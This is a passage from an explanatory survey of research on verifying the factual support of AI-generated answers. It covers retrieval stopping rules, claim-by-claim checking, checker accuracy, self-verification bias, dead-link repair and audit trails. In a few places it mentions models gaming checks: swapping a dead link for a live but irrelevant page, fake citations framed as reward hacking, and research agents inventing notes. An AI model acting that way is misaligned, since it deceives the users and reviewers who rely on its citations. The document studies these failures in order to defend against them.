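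A separate judge can make the decision instead. The one in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted 6.4% of insufficient contexts and wrongly rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. This caution is reasonable, since a wrong rejection usually only leads to another search. But the judge can make a mistake in every round. If its errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly accepting an insufficient context at least once in five rounds would be about 28%.

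Judges can also work poorly outside the system they were built for. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) reports that an existing judge, moved to a different search agent, made the results worse on eight of 200 questions and better on none.

Asking what is missing gives a judge something more definite to check than asking whether the evidence is enough. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) splits a question into requirements and searches for evidence to meet each one in turn. If a question compares two dates and the passages give only one, a judge can miss the gap when assessing the evidence as a whole, but finds it when checking each requirement. On three sets of multi-step questions, the method was more accurate than search agents and general sufficiency judges at deciding whether to answer, though its guarantee holds only if it identifies the requirements correctly.

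In *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026), the prompt permits another search only if the model can name a specific missing fact or write a query aimed at it. If the only reason for searching is to get "more detail", the model must stop. For the contractor's question, the model can easily name the missing fact, which is whether "most family benefits" includes parental leave. If the company has never written that down, no query will find it, so after a set number of attempts the assistant should say it couldn't find the answer and refer the contractor to the personnel office.

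## Checking each claim against its source

A system can also check its answer after writing it. It usually splits the answer into claims, finds the passages relevant to each one, tests whether they support it, and revises, removes or flags any claim that fails.

### The procedure step by step

Splitting an answer into claims takes more judgement than cutting it at full stops. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a method in which a model works through an answer sentence by sentence. The model discards anything that nobody could verify, then looks for ambiguity. "They will update the policy next year", for example, leaves open who will update which policy, and in which year. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, the model sets the whole sentence aside. Otherwise it rewrites the sentence as one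 or more claims that make sense on their own.

A claim can make sense on its own and still lack context needed to check it correctly. Suppose an article says that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker that finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI could mark this claim false, even though the article was right. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore judge a claim by whether adding the missing context would change the verdict.

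Models rarely misstate an answer when they split it into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One claim misstated the original, 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense, and three claims were missing. Even accurate splitting doesn't always improve the verdicts, though. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim helps when each part comes with its own evidence, but can make no difference or make verdicts worse when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts on the parts are unreliable.

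The checker then has to find the right passage, which may mean reading long evidence in pieces. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), a model read the evidence in windows of 80,000 characters, each overlapping the next by 8,000. It accepted a claim if at least one window supported it. A claim that combines a fact near the start of the evidence with one near the end could fail this test even though the evidence as a whole supports it.

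Verdicts also depend on what counts as support. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires the passages to establish the whole claim. The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) allows partial support and lets a specific instance support a general claim. Under that rule, a trial with twelve patients could support the statement that a drug lowers blood pressure in patients.

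The simplest way to handle claims that fail the check is to remove them, as in *PANINI-DR*, where software rebuilt each answer from the accepted claims alone. The writing model can also revise them, which works better when it gets specific evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases. It corrected all 33 after receiving evidence that ruled them out, but none after an uninformative reply. In a separate experiment, automatic checking removed a net ten errors in 64 cases and turned no correct answer into a wrong one.

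A claim that fails a check may still be true, so flagging is better than deleting when the checker can't settle a claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes checks on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of the 52 numbers that a rule-based program and a language model both accepted, 51 were traceable to their sources. But on its own, the program certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, so deleting every number it didn't certify would have removed the other two-thirds. The paper recommends letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for a person to review.

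### Supported facts, unsupported conclusion

Suppose the records for the Leeds site say that it fitted a new pump in March and had one breakdown in February and five in April. They also say that in April the site began running day and night. A manager asks about the breakdowns, and the model answers in three sentences:

> Leeds fitted a new pump in March. Breakdowns at the site rose from one in February to five in April. Leeds should go back to the old pump to bring them down again.

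| Extracted claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds fitted a new pump in March. | Maintenance record | Supported |
| Leeds had one breakdown in February. | February report | Supported |
| Leeds had five breakdowns in April. | April report | Supported |
| The site should go back to the old pump. | None sought | Dropped as advice |

The answer scores three out of three, but its advice depends on an unstated claim that the new pump caused the extra breakdowns. The longer running hours could explain them equally well. If the splitter had listed the causal claim, a strict checker should have rejected it, though a lenient one might have accepted the new pump and the later breakdowns as partial support.

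*The Warrant Gap* (2026) borrows the term "warrant" for what is missing here, which is the reason why evidence justifies a claim instead of merely accompanying it. Some checkers also test combinations of facts, as the prompt in *CLATTER* (2025) requires, but this would help only if the splitter had kept the conclusion.

Claims of absence can go unchecked in the same way. The checking prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) tells the model not to extract them unless the source directly contradicts them, on the grounds that absence can't be verified claim by claim. If a model read only 20 of 400 reports and none of the 20 mentioned the fault, a checker following this prompt would never test the model's claim that "no site reported the fault".

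In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test in which accurate events are arranged to tell a false story. They had a model list the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, then retell them in a different order. In one example, a man is violent, and his girlfriend then leaves him and goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

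FactScore, which checks facts one at a time, had an AUROC of 0.50 on this test, no better than chance. The same model, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.64 when it judged each text as a whole. Adding a check on the order of events improved on the claim-by-claim methods by over 8%. Newer models would probably judge whole texts better, but a larger model can't fix a method that discards the order of events before checking.

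The Leeds answer also omits the change in running hours, and an omission leaves no claim to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that omissions in chains of reasoning were harder for models to detect than contradictions or invented facts. Models caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, and both prompts had a 20% rate of false alarms. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound chains.

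### How accurate support checkers are

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each with a source document and a human verdict. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they keep and the share of unsupported claims they catch:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{supported kept}+\text{unsupported caught}}{2}$$

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published average as of 15 November 2026 was about 79.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their own system, which they sell, matched that average by combining three models from different providers. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of two of its models used alone.

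| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89.1 | 66.6 | 77.9 |
| Model B | 88.4 | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| GauntletScore | 81.9 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

The combination catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the third model, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% alone, compared with 80.0% for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance.

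How often a flag or a pass is correct depends on how many claims were unsupported to begin with. If 10 of every 100 claims are unsupported, GauntletScore would flag about 24 claims, only eight of them unsupported. Model A would flag about 16, about seven of them unsupported. Of the claims that passed, about 3% would still be unsupported with GauntletScore and 4% with Model A. A pass is therefore more reliable than a flag, and a system that deleted every flagged claim would delete more supported claims than unsupported ones.

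Results also differed widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. In summaries of full news articles, where one wrong detail often appears among correct ones, Model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported claims and GauntletScore caught 33. The errors that only GauntletScore caught included swapped sides and wrong times or quantities. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, often rejecting claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. A rule that compared numbers in the claim and the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

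Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, concluded that models' main weakness as citation checkers was rejecting good citations. They wrote a report on 25 subjects, planted errors in about 60% of its claims, and had eight models judge 624 pairs of claims and citations. One planted error called the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited calculus textbook defines it as infinite. The models rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors, but also 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. Even so, three of the eight wrongly accepted more citations than they wrongly rejected, partly because the report had many more bad citations than good ones. The eight models' F1 scores for factual support were between 0.65 and 0.75, too close to rank them, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision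 as the cheapest.

Single models showed the opposite pattern in LLM-AggreFact, accepting about a third of unsupported claims, and the difference may come from the kind of error. A model can reject a finite Taylor series using what it learned in training, without reading the source closely. For a detail about an unfamiliar meeting or news story, it has only the source to rely on. A checker that scores well on planted errors may therefore do worse on a company's files.

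Checkers also tend to accept a claim once they find support for its main statement. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims whose main statement was supported but whose less prominent parts were not. A similar claim about Leeds would be "Breakdowns rose to five in April, while running hours stayed the same". The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on claims about clinical trials.

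| Model | True claims | Ordinary false claims | False claims with a supported main part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash's score fell further on claims about charts, from 87.3% to 60.6%. When told to list every part of a claim and require support for each, the model caught more of these errors but also rejected more true claims. The instruction made it stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

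Liu and colleagues then gave the models a list of the separate facts needed for each verdict, which made no consistent difference. Statements of how those facts combine did help, and on clinical trials and tables, adding the conclusions that follow brought accuracy close to perfect. The models already had the facts, so the difficult step was combining them, which claim-by-claim checking leaves out.

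### When the checker shares the writer's weaknesses

Developers often have the same model write an answer and check it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When each model checked its own answers in a fresh conversation, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even though they didn't know who had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for their own errors. At these ratios, a model that accepted 60% of another model's wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

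Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the new answer repeated the original error or was consistent with it 79.0% of the time. After five rounds of checking and revising, at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers had been corrected, while between 66.9% and 96.0%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval.

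Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. In their proposed method, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, and the difference between the two answers becomes a small visual test. A fresh copy of the model, which knows neither answer, reports what it sees, and that observation decides whether the original answer stands. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hid the first answer. For a text, a similar check would ask how many weeks the handbook gives contractors instead of whether "sixteen weeks" is right. The researchers tested only images, where models may be more prone to these errors than with short passages.

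Using a different model as the checker should help, but the two models' errors may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that checkers have more trouble detecting a strong model's errors. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect.

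Two different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same faulty notes. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reviewing agents often see only the evidence the writing agent used. A reviewer can then confirm that a report agrees with its notes without discovering that a search agent invented one of them. To catch an invented note, the reviewer needs the original pages.

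Ordinary software can check arithmetic without a language model's weaknesses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that uses a logic solver to test financial claims against company filings. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. The survey found no criterion in the research it covered that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth, so formal proof can't yet protect this first step of the procedure.

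### Repairing dead links

Software can find dead links much more reliably than it can judge whether a source supports a claim. In an April 2026 study of commercial models and deep research agents, Rao and colleagues found that 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, depending on the system. In a larger set of 168,021 links from three models, 8.2% failed. The rate also differed between subjects. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

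Their software requested each page and counted error codes, failed connections and timeouts as failures. It excluded code 403, which usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked up the failed addresses in the Wayback Machine to tell vanished pages from invented ones.

Rao and colleagues turned this check into a tool that models could call while answering, so that they could replace failing links over several rounds. In a test on 435 questions, the share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of links still failed because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

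The final figures are probably somewhat too low. The study's detailed results also list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, and the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of each model's links. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead.

A working link may not support the claim it is cited for. The tool never compares a page with the claim beside it, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live but irrelevant page. Leung and colleagues built a report in which support was deliberately rare: 98.4% of links worked and 79.3% led to a relevant page, but only 18.4% supported the claim. Onweller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in ordinary reports.

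Even checking that a cited work exists can be difficult. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It confused works that didn't exist with works missing from its databases, and it couldn't determine whether a real work supported the claim.

### Making claims auditable

Since automatic checkers make many mistakes, people need to be able to check important claims themselves without redoing the research. Rasheed and colleagues propose that a deep research agent should store an explicit record of how it reached each claim. The record is a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each connection has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting connection also has a score for its strength. They suggest four measures:

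- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

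For the Leeds answer, the graph would connect three of the four claims to records, so coverage would be three out of four. The advice would have no complete path because nothing shows that the pump caused the breakdowns, and the manager could see which part to question. Keeping contradictions visible would have helped with Google's overview about Bob Marley's museum, since one linked page gave two different opening years.

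Rasheed and colleagues report no experiment on the complete proposal. They illustrate it with an invented comparison, in which coverage rises from 0.33 to 1.0 and soundness from 0.25 to 1.0. Other researchers have tested some of its parts. Provenance soundness is close to citation accuracy, which several studies have measured, and LLM-AggreFact indicates how well software can judge such accuracy. The proposal stores the user's requirements outside the conversation, and a similar method, keeping a separate list of constraints, worked well in tests of compaction.

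The other parts have less evidence. The paper doesn't measure how often a system would report real contradictions or how much time the graph would save an expert. It suggests counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a quick substitute for timing people. This count could mislead, since five short quotations may be faster to check than one long report.

Rasheed and colleagues also want checks to run while a system writes, so that unverified claims can't reach the reader. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a small working example in which software blocked publication of a set of criteria unless each quantitative claim matched an exact quotation at a stated place in its source. Five of the fifteen claims in the first draft failed, although the author had read the papers and written carefully. One contradicted its source and four were too broad.

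### Displays and prompts that help people check

An audit trail helps only if readers use it, and most people who see links never open them. Evidence may be more useful inside the explanation. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. For part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two of the systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then made a final choice.

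Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning that teams more often gave up a wrong answer for a right one. The players had the question in front of them and could immediately compare the explanation with it. A reader can check an answer just as quickly when the passage it quotes appears beside it, but not when the answer only links to a long report.

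The result is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign explanations at random. Systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways or faced easier questions. The result also comes from expert players of a game, who may check more carefully than someone looking up a leave policy.

Answers were more likely to be right when their explanations showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, but the players' choices followed surface features such as quotations and shared wording. Of the strongest predictors, only grounding in evidence was linked to both correctness and the players' trust. Adding quotations to a display without checking their relevance could therefore make wrong answers more persuasive. Confidence scores were little help, since teams that relied on them chose correctly only 52.3% of the time.

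A system can also prompt people to think before they accept an answer. The tournament did this by making teams commit to a guess before they saw the AI answers. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% for their first guesses to 81.7% for their final answers, and they rarely abandoned a correct guess for a wrong one. But every team had to guess first, so the study can't separate the effect of guessing first from the effect of the AI's help.

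Committing to a guess first may also do harm. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong guess, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. A prompt to look for evidence against the first guess might work better than a prompt to make one, but the tournament didn't test that.

With practice, teams got better at choosing between the two systems when they disagreed, and the share of correct choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Teams could see how their AI teammates performed on each question, but someone who reads a cited answer about company policy may not learn that it was wrong until much later.
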